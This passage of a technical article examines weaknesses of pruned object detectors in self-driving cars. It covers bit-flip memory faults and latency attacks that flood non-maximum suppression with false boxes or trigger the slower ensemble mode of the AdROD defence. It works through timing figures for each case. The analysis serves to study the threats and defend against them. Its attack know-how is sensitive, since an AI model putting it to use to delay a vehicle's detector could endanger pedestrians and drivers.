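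A car's computer would have to be badly damaged before a fifth of its weights were stuck at zero. A more realistic fault might flip one bit and turn a small weight into a huge one, which could do more harm than removing it. The study does not test such faults, and it removes single weights instead of channels. Its results give a carmaker no reason to believe that a network pruned to resist attacks also tolerates faulty memory.

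### Attacks that make the detector late

An attacker can also try to delay the answer instead of changing it. Pruned convolutions take almost the same time for every image, but the programs that process their output may take longer for some images than for others.

A detector proposes many overlapping boxes and then filters them using non-maximum suppression. In the version Wu and colleagues describe, this step first discards boxes with a confidence below a threshold, then removes those that overlap a more confident box too much. If few boxes overlap, the program may have to compare nearly every pair. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and almost 50 million for 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by designing a pattern that produces thousands of false boxes, each just confident enough to pass the threshold and far enough from the others to avoid removal. A program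 that tracks objects from frame to frame may then have to follow them all.

Suppose the network takes 15 milliseconds and the filtering takes 1, and pruning cuts the network's time to 10 milliseconds. If an attack raises the filtering time to 40 milliseconds, the detector takes 55 milliseconds without pruning and 50 with it, both over a 20-millisecond limit. The pruned network might also produce more false boxes than the original if pruning has lowered its confidence in classifying the background.

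Engineers can limit the delay by keeping only a fixed number of the most confident boxes, but false boxes may then displace the box around a real pedestrian. Raising the confidence threshold can also remove real objects, because an attack can lower their confidence. Wu and colleagues show a stop sign that the detector recovers only at a lower threshold.

Attackers could also target defences that do extra computation when they detect a possible attack. In one of its two modes, AdROD normally runs a single detector and starts a group of varied detectors when a tracked object suddenly disappears. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small YOLO detector processes 66.9 frames per second, and a group of ten generated detectors processes only 5.4. An attacker who could make a sign vanish from the detector's output at will might raise the time per frame from 15 milliseconds to 185. Even if pruning halved that,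 one frame would take about 93 milliseconds, nearly all of the 100 milliseconds the car has from sensor to decision.
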